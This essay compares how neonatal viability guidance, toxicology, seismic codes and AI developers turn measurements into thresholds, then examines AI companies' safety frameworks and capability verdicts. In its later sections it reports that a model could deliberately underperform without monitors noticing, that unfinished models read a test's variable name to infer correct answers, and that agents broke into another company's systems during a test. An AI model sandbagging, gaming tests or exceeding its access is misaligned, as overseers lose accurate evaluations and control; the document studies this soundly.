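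BAPM still uses one cutoff on gestational age, 22+0 weeks. It tells doctors not to offer active treatment to babies born before then, because it counts them all as being at extremely high risk. Doctors also shouldn't give steroids before 22+0. If nobody has dated the pregnancy by scan but the baby is probably past 22+0, doctors should start breathing support unless the baby is clearly younger or weighs under 350 grams.

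The survivors at 21 weeks in Iowa make it doubtful that every baby born before 22 weeks has a risk above 90%, although that hospital's results may not apply in Britain. Like the older cutoffs, the 22-week floor can also seem correct because babies born before it die without treatment, and their deaths appear to support it.

### What happened after 2019

Smith and colleagues compared births at 22 weeks in England and Wales in the two years before 2020 and the two years after.

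| Babies born at 22 weeks | 2018–19 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| Alive when labour started | 524 | 477 |
| Received active treatment | 59 | 183 |
| Admitted to a neonatal unit | 39 | 134 |
| Died after admission | 26 | 95 |
| Survived to discharge | 13 | 39 |
| Survival of treated babies | 22.0% | 21.3% |

The number of babies treated and the number of survivors both tripled. The new guidance very probably caused most of the increase in treatment. The share of babies treated at 22 weeks began to rise while BAPM was consulting on its draft, jumped when the framework came out, and stayed high, whereas treatment at 23 and 24 weeks barely changed.

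Doctors treated 124 more babies than before, and 26 more survived, which is 21%. The additional babies seem to have done about as well as those whom doctors would have treated anyway, even though their prospects looked worse. The share of treated babies who weighed under 500 grams rose from 46% to 64%, and the share born in the first four days of the gestational week rose from 19% to 31%. Better preparation may have made up for these disadvantages. In north-west England, *Perinatal optimisation for periviable birth and outcomes* found that the share of 22-week babies whose mothers received any steroids rose from 33% to 94%, though only half received a full course. So few babies survived in the first period that the survival rate could also have changed noticeably without the study detecting it.

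The number of babies who died after intensive care also rose, from 26 to 95. Half of those who died in 2020–21 received four days of care or less, but a quarter received 11 days or more. Total days of neonatal care for babies born at 22 weeks rose from 2,535 to 6,840, but the total per survivor fell slightly, from 195 days to 175. Of the 39 survivors in the second period, 14 had no major complication apart from chronic lung disease, which almost all of them had.

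Smith and colleagues suspect that doctors moved from treating selected babies to treating babies more widely, instead of assessing each one's risk as BAPM intended. Their figures partly support this. Before the change, doctors treated babies in the last three days of the week five times as often as those in the first four days, and afterwards just over twice as often (54% against 23%). The gap between heavier and lighter babies also narrowed. However, doctors had treated boys and girls about equally often before the change, and afterwards they treated girls more often (46% against 34%), as a risk-based approach would recommend.

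The 2026 revision responds to similar concerns. BAPM says feedback showed that the risk-based approach needed "greater emphasis and clarity to avoid misinterpretation". It doesn't describe the misreading, but the changes suggest that some doctors took 22+0 as the new week for treatment. In the revised text, BAPM insists on comfort care for babies at extremely high risk, adds the example cases, and warns that most babies born before 23 weeks in hospitals without an intensive care unit belong in that band. Over the four years that Smith and colleagues studied, 5 of the 43 babies born at 22 weeks in such hospitals and treated after birth survived (12%), against 47 of 181 in specialist hospitals (26%). If a third of survivors are severely impaired, the chance of a poor outcome in the first group is about 92%, just over the cutoff, although a sample of 43 makes this estimate very uncertain.

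### Objections and BAPM's replies

BAPM published the comments on its 2019 draft and its replies to them. Some respondents thought treatment at 22 weeks was a mistake. Oladipo Aworinde of University Hospitals Plymouth asked whether it was right to recommend resuscitation when a baby had a two in ten chance of surviving without severe impairment, few units had experience with such babies, and resources were limited. BAPM replied that it was offering fully informed parents an option, not recommending treatment. It accepted that the framework would lead to more transfers before birth and potentially more children surviving with disability.

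Another dispute was about the denominator for the survival figures. Joanna Behrsin, a consultant neonatologist, argued that it should include all babies alive before or around the start of labour, because that is when doctors counsel parents. Survival in that group was 5% at 22 weeks and 28% at 23, so the whole of week 22 looked to Behrsin like extremely high risk. BAPM kept to live-born babies who receive treatment. It argued that the wider group includes babies who die because doctors and parents chose comfort care, and that counting them makes treatment look less effective than it is and risks a self-fulfilling prophecy. Parents' organisations also advised that several denominators would confuse families.

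Smith and colleagues, by contrast, prefer to count from the start of labour when they compare countries or periods, because hospitals differ in which very early births they record as live births. At 22 weeks, the share recorded as live births rose from 56% to 67% between their two periods. Their preference fits BAPM's advice to match the denominator to the decision.

Behrsin nevertheless had a point about parents who must decide during labour. They need the chance of survival for a baby who is alive now and whom doctors plan to treat. None of the published survival rates is for exactly this group, but the number lies between the 8% for all babies alive in labour and the 21% for treated babies, which leaves out deaths during labour.

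Publishing the counts behind the percentages at least lets readers check them. BAPM's 2026 framework lists survival among babies born at 22 weeks and admitted in 2020–21 as 33.3%, but its own counts, 39 of 134, give 29.1%. The printed percentage matches the one for 2018–19.

Behrsin also found the risk chart confusing and suggested simpler shading by gestational age, with the other factors listed separately. BAPM modified the chart and added worked scenarios, but kept risk as the basis. There is a reasonable case for the simpler rule, because labour can progress too fast for a detailed assessment and a rule by week is easy to apply and check. Wilkinson concedes in Gillam and colleagues that it is simple. *Neonatologists' Resuscitation Decisions at Birth for Extremely Premature Infants* reports interviews with 20 Belgian neonatologists, all of whom used the weekly thresholds in their guidelines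 to some extent. Fourteen generally agreed with the thresholds, but five treated the guideline as a rigid protocol, and the results from Tyson and colleagues suggest that this would misjudge many babies. A sensible compromise is to use the week as a first estimate when time is short and adjust it when there is time, which is close to what BAPM now advises.

Better prediction can't settle how much say parents should have, because people could agree on a baby's exact position on the outcome curve and still disagree about what to do. In one of BAPM's examples, a woman at 23 weeks and 6 days asks for comfort care because she fears severe disability. Her baby is a well-grown girl at moderate risk, so BAPM recommends active treatment, with the option of withdrawing it later. In Gillam and colleagues, the clinical ethicist Lynn Gillam instead asks whether the parents' choice would harm the child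 so badly that doctors should override it. In a case at 24 weeks, Gillam said no, because comfort care would spare the baby months of painful treatment with an uncertain result. Wilkinson thought overriding the parents would be justified if the baby had a better than even chance of surviving without profound impairment.

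## What does a pass or fail verdict lose?

A pass or fail verdict dichotomises an AI model's test score, meaning that it reduces the score to two classes, as when a doctor records blood pressure only as high or normal. Medical researchers dichotomise their data so often that statisticians have studied the drawbacks in detail. The practice continues, and *Discretizing continuous variables in nutrition and obesity research* reports that a search for "median split" and "obesity" in publications since 2020 found 1,350 results.

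### The statistical cost of two classes

A median split divides cases into a lower and an upper half. Altman and Royston (2006), in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, estimate that a study that splits its measurement this way is as likely to miss a real relationship as one that discards about a third of its cases.

The figure follows from a short calculation. Let *x* be a measurement that follows a bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let *d* be +1 for cases above the median and −1 for cases below it. The correlation between the two is the average distance of *x* from zero:

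corr(*x*, *d*) = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80

If an outcome rises in a straight line with *x* and has a correlation of *r* with it, its correlation with the split measurement *d* is only 0.80*r*. The number of cases needed to detect a weak correlation is proportional to 1/*r*², so 100 cases measured with *d* give about the same chance of detecting it as 64 cases (100 × 0.80²) measured with *x*. Using *d* instead of *x* is therefore equivalent to discarding about 36% of the cases.

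An uneven split loses more information than an even one. If the cutoff separates the top tenth from the rest, 100 cases provide only as much information as 34 cases with exact values. Using more groups reduces the loss, with four equal groups preserving 86% of the information and five preserving 90%. Altman and Royston report that, in a real dataset of patients with a chronic liver disease, a model using the exact level of bilirubin, a substance in the blood, explained 31% more of the variation than a model using a median split.

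Researchers may later want to know whether AI models with higher scores are involved in more incidents. If companies have published only pass or fail verdicts, researchers will need data on at least 50% more models to find out than if they had the scores.

Two classes also hide differences within each class. Suppose the American neonatal network had reported only two survival figures, one for babies born before 25 weeks and one for babies born at 25 weeks or later, and that each week had the same number of births. The figures would be 43% and 88%. Survival at 24 and 25 weeks would seem to differ by 44 percentage points, when the real gap is nine. Babies born at 22 and 24 weeks would seem equally likely to survive, although their survival rates differ by 59 points. Readers also couldn't tell that the gains shrink with each week, because a straight line fits any two points. *State of the art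 in selection of variables and functional forms* makes the same point about all two-group analyses.

Measurement error is most likely to change the verdict when a model's true score is near the cutoff. If scores on the invented hacking test from the first section, which has a cutoff of 50, have a standard error of 4 points, a model whose true score is 48 has a 31% chance of scoring above the cutoff. A model whose true score is 52 has the same chance of scoring below it. For a model whose true score is 70, a wrong verdict is practically impossible.

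A verdict also depends on where the cutoff is set. Altman and Royston warn researchers never to try several cutoffs and keep the one with the most convincing result, because this exaggerates the difference between the groups and makes the confidence interval too narrow. If a report includes the scores, readers can move the cutoff and check whether the conclusion still holds.

Categories are still useful. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)* accepts that doctors need them to make decisions, but says researchers don't need them for analysis. The next problem is where a decision-maker should set the cutoff.

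### Where to set the line for action

Clinical decision theory derives the line from the harm done by each of the two possible mistakes. Habbema (1995), in *Clinical decision theory*, works through the case of a patient who may have a blood clot in a deep vein. Without treatment, a patient with a clot has a 10% chance of dying from it. Blood thinners reduce that to 2%, but they give a patient who has no clot a 1% chance of fatal bleeding. Treatment therefore saves 8 percentage points of mortality if there is a clot and costs 1 point if there isn't. The two balance when

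8 × *p* = 1 × (1 − *p*)

where *p* is the probability of a clot. This gives *p* = 1/9, or 11%. Doctors should treat above that probability and hold off below it. The general formula is harm / (harm + benefit). If a doctor knows only that the benefit is between 5 and 15 times the harm, the threshold lies somewhere between 6% and 17%.

Doctors can also order another test. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, showed that this option creates two thresholds, and that testing is the best choice between them. In Habbema's example, an X-ray of the veins settles the diagnosis but kills 0.2% of patients. It is worth doing when the probability of a clot is between 2.5% and 80%. The doctor should send the patient home if the probability is below that range and start treatment at once if it is above. A doctor told only "clot likely" or "clot unlikely" could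 not apply these thresholds.

The same reasoning applies to a safeguard on an AI model. Suppose the safeguard costs *c*, a loss of size *L* will occur with probability *p* if nobody acts, and the safeguard removes a fraction *e* of that loss. Without it, the expected loss is *pL*. With it, the total expected cost is *c* + *p*(1 − *e*)*L*. The safeguard is cheaper when

*c* + *p*(1 − *e*)*L* < *pL*, which simplifies to *p* > *c* / (*eL*)

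This is Habbema's formula in another form. The harm of an unnecessary safeguard is *c*, the net benefit of a necessary one is *eL* − *c*, and the two add up to *eL*.

Suppose the safeguard costs $10 million and halves the loss. A company that expects to lose $1 billion if the outcome occurs should adopt the safeguard when *p* exceeds $10 million/$500 million, or 2%. A government that also counts the harm to everyone else may put the loss at $10 billion, which lowers the threshold to 0.2%.

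Now suppose that evaluators estimate *p* at 1%. The safeguard costs $10 million and would prevent an expected loss of $5 million for the company or $50 million for the government, so it is worth buying only for the government. If the evaluators publish only "below threshold", using the company's 2% cutoff, the government can't tell that it should act. A 0.2% cutoff would help the government but lead the company to overspend. If the evaluators publish the 1% estimate, each can apply its own threshold.

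Weather forecasters have measured this effect. In *Predictability and economic value*, Richardson considers people who can pay a cost *C* to avoid a loss *L* completely. They should act when the probability of bad weather exceeds *C*/*L*, which is the formula above with *e* = 1. Richardson found that yes-or-no five-day rain forecasts from the winter of 2001–02 gave some users up to 40% of the savings of a perfect forecast, but were worthless to anyone whose *C*/*L* was below 0.2 or above 0.6. Probability forecasts were better for every user and helped a much wider range of them.

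Part of that advantage came from better information, because forecasters got the probabilities by running the weather model many times instead of once. But Richardson also turned the probabilities back into yes-or-no forecasts, with cutoffs at 20%, 50% and 80%, and each version served only some users well. A single cutoff may serve most users poorly. Richardson cites estimated cost-loss ratios of 0.02–0.05 for orchard owners, 0.01–0.12 for airlines deciding how much fuel to load and 0.125 for councils gritting roads. All are below 0.2, though they concern weather other than rain.

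Richardson notes that the formula assumes people can put a number on every consequence and care only about their average expense. If one large loss would bankrupt a company, the company should act at a lower probability than the formula gives. The probabilities must also be reliable, meaning that it rains on about 20% of the days with a 20% forecast. Weather forecasters can check this within weeks and correct their figures, but nobody has a comparable record for catastrophes caused by AI.

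### From "no observed effect" to the benchmark dose

Toxicologists traditionally based safe doses on a cutoff called the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL), the highest dose in an animal study at which researchers found no evidence of harm. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) has preferred a method based on outcome curves since 2009, and its scientific committee explains why in More, Bampidis and colleagues (2022), *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment*.

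The main trouble with the NOAEL is that weak studies tend to produce higher values, which make a substance look safer. An invented substance shows how. Suppose it harms no animals in the untreated group, and that the share harmed at dose *d*, in milligrams per kilogram of body weight, is

P(harm | *d*) = 1 − e^(−*d*/100)

The true share is then 10% at a dose of 10, 26% at 30 and 63% at 100. Two laboratories test these doses, using a standard significance test to compare each group with the untreated animals. The laboratory with 10 animals per group has only a 9% chance of a significant result at a dose of 30, so it will usually report 30 as the NOAEL, although that dose harms a quarter of the animals. The laboratory with 50 animals per group will almost certainly detect the harm at 30, and will most often report 10.

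Real NOAELs have the same weakness. According to More and colleagues, the average effect at the NOAEL is close to 10% for outcomes that an animal either has or doesn't have. An AI evaluator who finds "no significant uplift" in a trial with ten novices per group is in the same position as the smaller laboratory.

The benchmark dose starts from the size of the effect. Toxicologists choose a small but meaningful change, such as harm to 10% of animals, fit a curve to the results at all doses, and read off the dose at which the curve reaches that change. For the invented substance, this means solving 1 − e^(−*d*/100) = 0.10, which gives

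*d* = −100 × ln(0.90) ≈ 10.5

Both laboratories are now estimating the same quantity. The small laboratory's estimate will be less certain, which lowers the permitted dose, because regulators normally use the lower end of the interval around the benchmark dose. A company that wants a higher permitted dose therefore has a reason to pay for a better study, whereas under the NOAEL it had a reason to run a worse one.

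Toxicologists still end up with a single number, and they apply safety factors to it to set an acceptable daily intake, much as before. But the number now has a stated meaning, the dose below which the effect is probably smaller than 10%. The method also depends on the shape of the fitted curve, so EFSA averages over several shapes. When the data are poor, the interval can be so wide that its lower end is of little use for regulation, and toxicologists have to rely on judgement.

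### Fragility curves and the risk of collapse

Earthquake engineers use an outcome curve called a fragility curve, which gives the probability that a building will collapse at each intensity of shaking. The most widely used form, according to GEM's *Lognormal Fragility Functions*, part of the documentation for a set of earthquake-risk software, is

P(collapse | *a*) = Φ(ln(*a*/θ) / β)

Here *a* is the intensity of shaking and θ is the intensity at which half of such buildings would collapse. A larger β makes the curve rise more gradually. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1.

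A fragility curve doesn't show how often strong shaking happens. Engineers get that from a hazard curve, *H*(*a*), the number of times per year that shaking at a site exceeds *a*. Multiplying the chance of collapse at each intensity by the frequency of that intensity, and adding up the results, gives the annual rate of collapse:

λ = ∫ P(collapse | *a*) × |d*H*/d*a*| d*a*

The probability of collapse within 50 years is then 1 − (1 − λ)^50.

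American building codes used to rely on a cutoff. In most of the country, engineers designed for the shaking that had a 2% chance of being exceeded in 50 years, or about once in 2,500 years. Luco, Ellingwood and colleagues (2007), in *Risk-Targeted versus Current Seismic Design Maps for the Conterminous United States*, asked whether this made buildings equally safe everywhere. They estimated that a building designed to the code has a 10% chance of collapse at the design level of shaking, with β at 0.8. The formula then gives a 1.6% chance of collapse at half that level and a 34% chance at double that level.

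The table applies this curve to two invented sites, with shaking simplified to three intensities.

| Shaking, compared with the design level | Chance of collapse | Coastal site: times in 10,000 years | Inland site: times in 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 1.6% | 60 | 10 |
| Equal | 10% | 3 | 3 |
| Double | 34% | 1 | 1 |

Both sites reach or exceed the design level four times in 10,000 years, so the old code would have treated them as equally dangerous. At the coastal site, the expected number of collapses in 10,000 years is

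60 × 0.016 + 3 × 0.10 + 1 × 0.34 = 1.60

The same sum for the inland site gives 0.80. Over 50 years, the risk of collapse is about 0.8% on the coast and 0.4% inland. Shaking below the design level accounts for 60% of the coastal risk, because a small chance of collapse adds up when the shaking is frequent. Likewise, an AI model that scores below a capability threshold could do more harm than one that scores above it if far more people use the weaker model for attacks.

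Luco and colleagues found differences of this kind in real hazard data. A site near San Francisco and one near Memphis had almost the same design level, but the probability of collapse in 50 years was 1.1% at the San Francisco site and 0.7% at the Memphis site. The probability differed by a factor of almost four between some other places in the United States.

The 2012 International Building Code then adopted maps that aim for a 1% probability of collapse in 50 years in most places, as Luco, Liu and Rukstales (2017) describe in *A Risk-Targeted Alternative to Deterministic Capping of Maximum Considered Earthquake Ground Motion*. The 1% is still a cutoff, but it applies to the outcome people care about. Near very active faults, the codes kept an older rule that caps the design level. In those areas, home to 11–12 million people, the calculated risk was mostly 2–3% and reached 9.5% in places.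 Someone who knew only that a building there met the code would have had no reason to suspect the higher risk.

Engineers know the hazard curve from records and geology and can simulate collapses on a computer, but the fragility curve may still not transfer from one place to another. Liel, Luco and colleagues (2015), in *Modifications to risk-targeted seismic design maps for subduction and near-fault hazards*, warn that a generic curve may understate the risk where earthquakes differ greatly from those used to build it. A curve for AI models would have the same problem if evaluators built it from one kind of user or task and applied it to another.

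### When a verdict loses little

A verdict is nearly as good as a curve when the outcome changes abruptly at the cutoff. Luco and colleagues noted in 2007 that the old design maps would have given every site the same risk if buildings always collapsed above the design level and never below it. For an AI model, how much a verdict loses depends on how wide the steep part of the curve is. In the invented example from the first section, a novice's chance of success rises from 5% to 95% over about 47 points of test score, so models on the same side of a cutoff can carry very different risks. If the same rise took three points, almost every model would be either clearly useless to a novice or clearly dangerous in a novice's hands, and a cutoff within those three points would classify nearly all of them correctly.

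A verdict is also enough when a single decision-maker has one decision to make and its costs are fixed. If the company in the earlier example is the only party that will act on the result, it needs to know only whether the probability is above 2%. More precision can be useless. A chapter from National Academies Press describes a patient whose probability of disease would be 98% after an abnormal exercise test and 76% after a normal one. If the doctor would treat at either probability, there is no point in doing the test.

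Public reports on AI models rarely meet this condition, because regulators, customers, insurers and rival companies all read them and face different costs. Parents in BAPM's middle band similarly differ in their views on disability. A single reader's costs can also change, so a verdict can go out of date even if the probability stays the same. If the $10 million safeguard becomes available for $1 million, the company's threshold falls from 2% to 0.2%, and a verdict based on 2% no longer fits its decision. Whether verdicts make it easier to hold companies to their commitments is a separate question.

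Finally, there may be too little data to support a curve. *Cumulative Frameworks as a Pragmatic Alternative to Multivariable Modeling* argues that when a medical study records few deaths or other outcomes, a continuous model can be unstable, and a cutoff chosen in advance on clinical grounds may be a reasonable compromise. Evaluations of AI models often face this problem because a long hacking exercise is expensive to repeat. One success in five attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 4% to 62%, and a curve drawn through several such points would mostly reflect the shape the analyst assumed.

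If evaluators have made only five attempts, they have good reason not to draw a curve, but they can still publish the counts. A pass or fail verdict based on the same five attempts is just as uncertain. If evaluators publish "one success in five", other people can add their own attempts to the total, and after 50 or 100 there may be enough to plot one point on a curve.

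## How do AI developers report dangerous capabilities now?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each set out their capability thresholds in a safety framework. Their verdicts on whether a model has reached a threshold mostly appear in system cards, the long reports that companies publish with new models. Since 2026, Anthropic has also published periodic reports on the risk from its models as a group.

### The three frameworks

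The latest versions are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026), and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025). In the table, a "misaligned" AI is one that pursues goals its developers did not intend.

| Company | Thresholds | Who judges | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Help with known chemical or biological weapons; help with novel ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Safeguards planned for each threshold, and a published account of the remaining risk |
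| OpenAI | High and Critical levels in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, makes recommendations | At High, no release until safeguards are sufficient; at Critical, safeguards during development too |
| Google | Critical levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research; lower "tracked" levels for weapons and for stealth | An internal governance body | A reasoned safety case before release, and recommended security levels for the model's weights |

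A model reaches Anthropic's lower weapons threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use a known weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher threshold, CB-2, if it can replace the few specialists who could develop a new weapon with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. Unlike the other two companies, Anthropic sets no threshold for cyberattacks in this policy.

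Google also sets alert thresholds that a model should reach before a critical level. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google's staff, with outside experts if needed, assess how far it is from the critical level. If they find that the risk is acceptable and the model is far from the critical level, they may change the alert threshold.

None of the three companies states what probability of harm it would accept. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently" minimise the risk, Google wants the risk at an "acceptable level", and Anthropic recommends that companies show that users will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. Google comes closest to a risk threshold, because it defines its critical levels for misuse by the additional expected harm, which depends on the number of attempts, their probability of success and the harm per success. But it gives no number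 for any of these. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document for regulators, does quantify severity, as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

An "acceptable" verdict can also depend on what other companies have released. Google may count the added risk from a release as low if rivals already offer similar models with weaker safeguards. Anthropic allows such arguments too, but its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve any decision that relies heavily on them. An "acceptable" verdict therefore doesn't mean that the probability of harm is small.

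### How many tests become one verdict

Readers can follow how OpenAI reached its biology verdict on GPT-6 Astra, a model it released in September 2026, because the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes the scores. A model reaches the High level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI tested for this mainly with four sets of questions about laboratory work. For three of them, the indicative threshold is roughly the score that one expert in five beats. For the fourth set, on tacit knowledge, which people normally gain by doing the work, it is the score that the experts' most common answers would earn.

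| Question set | Questions | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Published protocols | 108 | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Unpublished protocols | 156 | 36% | 48% | 63% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers because it trains the model to refuse some dangerous requests, and a refusal doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge. On that basis Astra exceeded three of four thresholds, and as a precaution OpenAI treated it as High.

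The count of three could easily have been two or four. Counting refusals as wrong would lower Astra's tacit knowledge score by 16 questions out of 60, which would put it below the threshold. On the published protocols, a score of 45% on 108 questions has a 95% interval of about 36–55%, which includes the threshold of 54%. OpenAI also suspects that two of the sets have become so easy that they no longer distinguish between strong models.

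The scores compare Astra with experts on written questions. They don't measure how much more often a novice would succeed in a laboratory with Astra's help, and OpenAI notes that laboratory trials might change its conclusion.

OpenAI used four tests of biological design for the Critical level, and Astra scored below the threshold on all of them. It came closest on one test, scoring 0.53 against a threshold of 0.60. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had almost exactly the same score as Astra on that test. OpenAI calls the thresholds preliminary, and it set three of them partly by surveying 14 outside experts. Because OpenAI publishes the scores, readers who would have chosen a lower threshold can apply their own.

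The tests can also be faulty. OpenAI retired an older test after finding that some unfinished versions of the model had used the name of a variable in the test's software to work out how many answers were correct.

### Ruling a danger out

OpenAI says in its governance framework that some evaluations can help show that a model hasn't reached a threshold for dangerous capability, but that a high score doesn't establish that it has. For example, a model probably can't guide a novice through laboratory work if it can't answer questions about it, but it may be of little practical use even if it answers them well.

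Suppose 200 out of 1,000 models are dangerous. A test gives a high score to 98% of the dangerous models and to half of the harmless ones. Then 404 models get a low score, and only four of them (1%) are dangerous. The other 596 get a high score, and 196 of them (33%) are dangerous. A model with a low score is therefore almost certainly harmless, but most models with a high score are harmless too.

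OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had, even without direct evidence. This is sensible if a missed danger would do far more harm than an unnecessary safeguard. But "we cannot rule it out" would be true both of a model with a 33% chance of being dangerous and of one with a 95% chance.

A low score is reassuring only if the model performed as well as it could. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, OpenAI found that it could deliberately underperform without the monitors noticing. In the example, if a fifth of the dangerous models that would have scored high underperformed on purpose, about 43 of the 443 models with low scores would be dangerous, so the chance of danger after a low score would be 10% instead of 1%. OpenAI also treats its test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may find better ways to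 draw out its abilities.

### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from 2023, tied each level of capability to a set of safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. A cutoff with a fixed consequence like this works only if someone can tell when a model has crossed it.

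Anthropic began to loosen the rule in October 2024. It stopped relying on tests specified in advance, which it thought could miss new risks or trigger safeguards too early. Instead, it required an argument that a model was still far enough from each threshold. It also dropped its numerical safety margin between current models and the thresholds, because the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large the margin should be.

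In February 2026, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, even though its policy required one only for models above the threshold.

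Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. It described a "zone of ambiguity" around the thresholds, where it is unclear whether a model has crossed them. But the main reason it gives in the policy for the change is a collective action problem. If one company pauses while others continue with weaker safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own.

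The new policy added Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. For each threat, the company must assess the risk that remains after its safeguards, state whether it thinks a model has crossed the relevant threshold, and explain whether the benefits justify the risk. It must also say where it has removed text from the public version, and at least 200 employees receive the full version. Outside review is required only if the Trust asks for it, or if a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public version leaves out important information.

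The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Koessler and colleagues' case for setting limits early also applies here, because a company that decides after seeing the results can usually find an argument for continuing.

The rewrite changed both what Anthropic publishes and what it promises to do, and the two changes need separate justifications. Ambiguity around the thresholds is a good reason to publish more than a verdict, but a weaker reason to drop a commitment to pause, because a company could also commit to pausing whenever it can't rule out a danger. The case for dropping the commitment depends mostly on the argument about competitors, which better measurement wouldn't settle.

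Anthropic has also kept changing the thresholds. One way to cross the threshold for automated research is for AI to double the rate of AI progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two did before. If progress is normally ninefold a year, it would become 81-fold. Anthropic clarified this definition in April 2026 and changed it again in July. Under the July version, a model would not cross the threshold if overall progress stayed constant, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. "Not crossed" therefore meant something slightly different in July than in February. If Anthropic published its estimate of the rate of progress each time, readers could compare the two dates under either definition.

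### Anthropic's biology verdicts

In biology, Anthropic has judged that several of its 2026 models, including Claude Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5, reach CB-1 but not CB-2. It called the CB-2 judgement less clear for Mythos 5 than for earlier models, and held it "with some uncertainty" for Mythos 5.1.

Readers can learn very little about probability from these verdicts. If the chance that a model had crossed CB-2 rose from 5% to 40% between two releases, the verdict could remain "not crossed", and readers could only infer the change from the wording around it. Even if the developer published the 40%, it would be the probability that the model has a certain ability, not the probability that someone uses it to build a weapon.

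Outsiders can't easily check the verdicts either. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, says Anthropic depends on evaluations that need a lot of human labour. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of had appeared in May 2026. Expert judgements may well be the best evidence on whether a model can replace a rare specialist, but they are expensive to repeat and hard to compare between models.

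In practice, Anthropic doesn't wait until a model has clearly crossed a threshold. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* notes that the company introduced protective measures for both kinds of weapon although it judged that the model had reached only the lower threshold. The essay proposes keeping the thresholds as red lines and adding warning levels between them, based on how far a model removes the obstacles to making a weapon. Like Altman and Royston's four or five groups, these levels would preserve some of the information that a single cutoff discards. They would be even more useful if developers reported a measured success rate for each one.

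### OpenAI's Critical rating

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical cyber rating for GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached that level. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

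The first announcement led OpenAI to pause work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and to begin monitoring all agents that ran on it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks after a separate incident in which its agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. It released Astra on 3 September with the model's most advanced cyber abilities restricted, after judging that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk.

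OpenAI gave three kinds of evidence for the rating. Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark that uses known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recent ones, and Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests led by experts, Astra found and exploited unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system that were both well protected. OpenAI had kept GPT-5.6 below Critical because that model could find flaws but couldn't carry out complete attacks on such targets by itself.

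This is strong evidence that Astra can do what the definition describes. A convincing demonstration is enough for a capability rating, but estimating a probability requires counting attempts and successes on a defined set of targets. The test with 20 flaws comes closer to providing such a count, but it is small. If a model tried each flaw once and exploited half of them, the 95% interval for its success rate would be 30–70%.

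The rating also can no longer show whether the danger is growing. Critical is OpenAI's highest level, so a later model that reached it would get the same rating as Astra, even if it succeeded much more often.

OpenAI reports more about probability when it describes its safeguards. On a set of cyber requests designed to get around the model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who could make ten independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of success, would get through at least once with a probability of

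1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 59%

Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has further safeguards behind the refusals, so the real figure could be very different. But the calculation shows why a single refusal rate isn't enough. The system card also plots a more useful measure, the share of cases in which the model resists every attack, against the number of attempts an attacker is allowed. This is an outcome curve, although it measures protection rather than harm.

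### A "low" risk of misalignment

According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic's 186-page Risk Report of August 2026 covers three threats: misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic raised its rating for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", but noted that the evidence could plausibly support "very low".

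In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic accepts that a developer's argument that its models are safe may at first rely heavily on their limited abilities. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the developer would probably also need to restrict and monitor the models, or show that they don't tend to deceive people.

Models become more capable every few months, so it matters why a model's risk is rated low. If the risk is low because the model has limited ability, the rating could go out of date with the next release, whereas risk kept low by safeguards might stay low. An estimate of risk at several levels of capability could show this difference, which a single word or percentage can't.

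Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a good argument for outside review with full access. It also means that anyone who read only the public report would probably have been too confident in Anthropic's safeguards.

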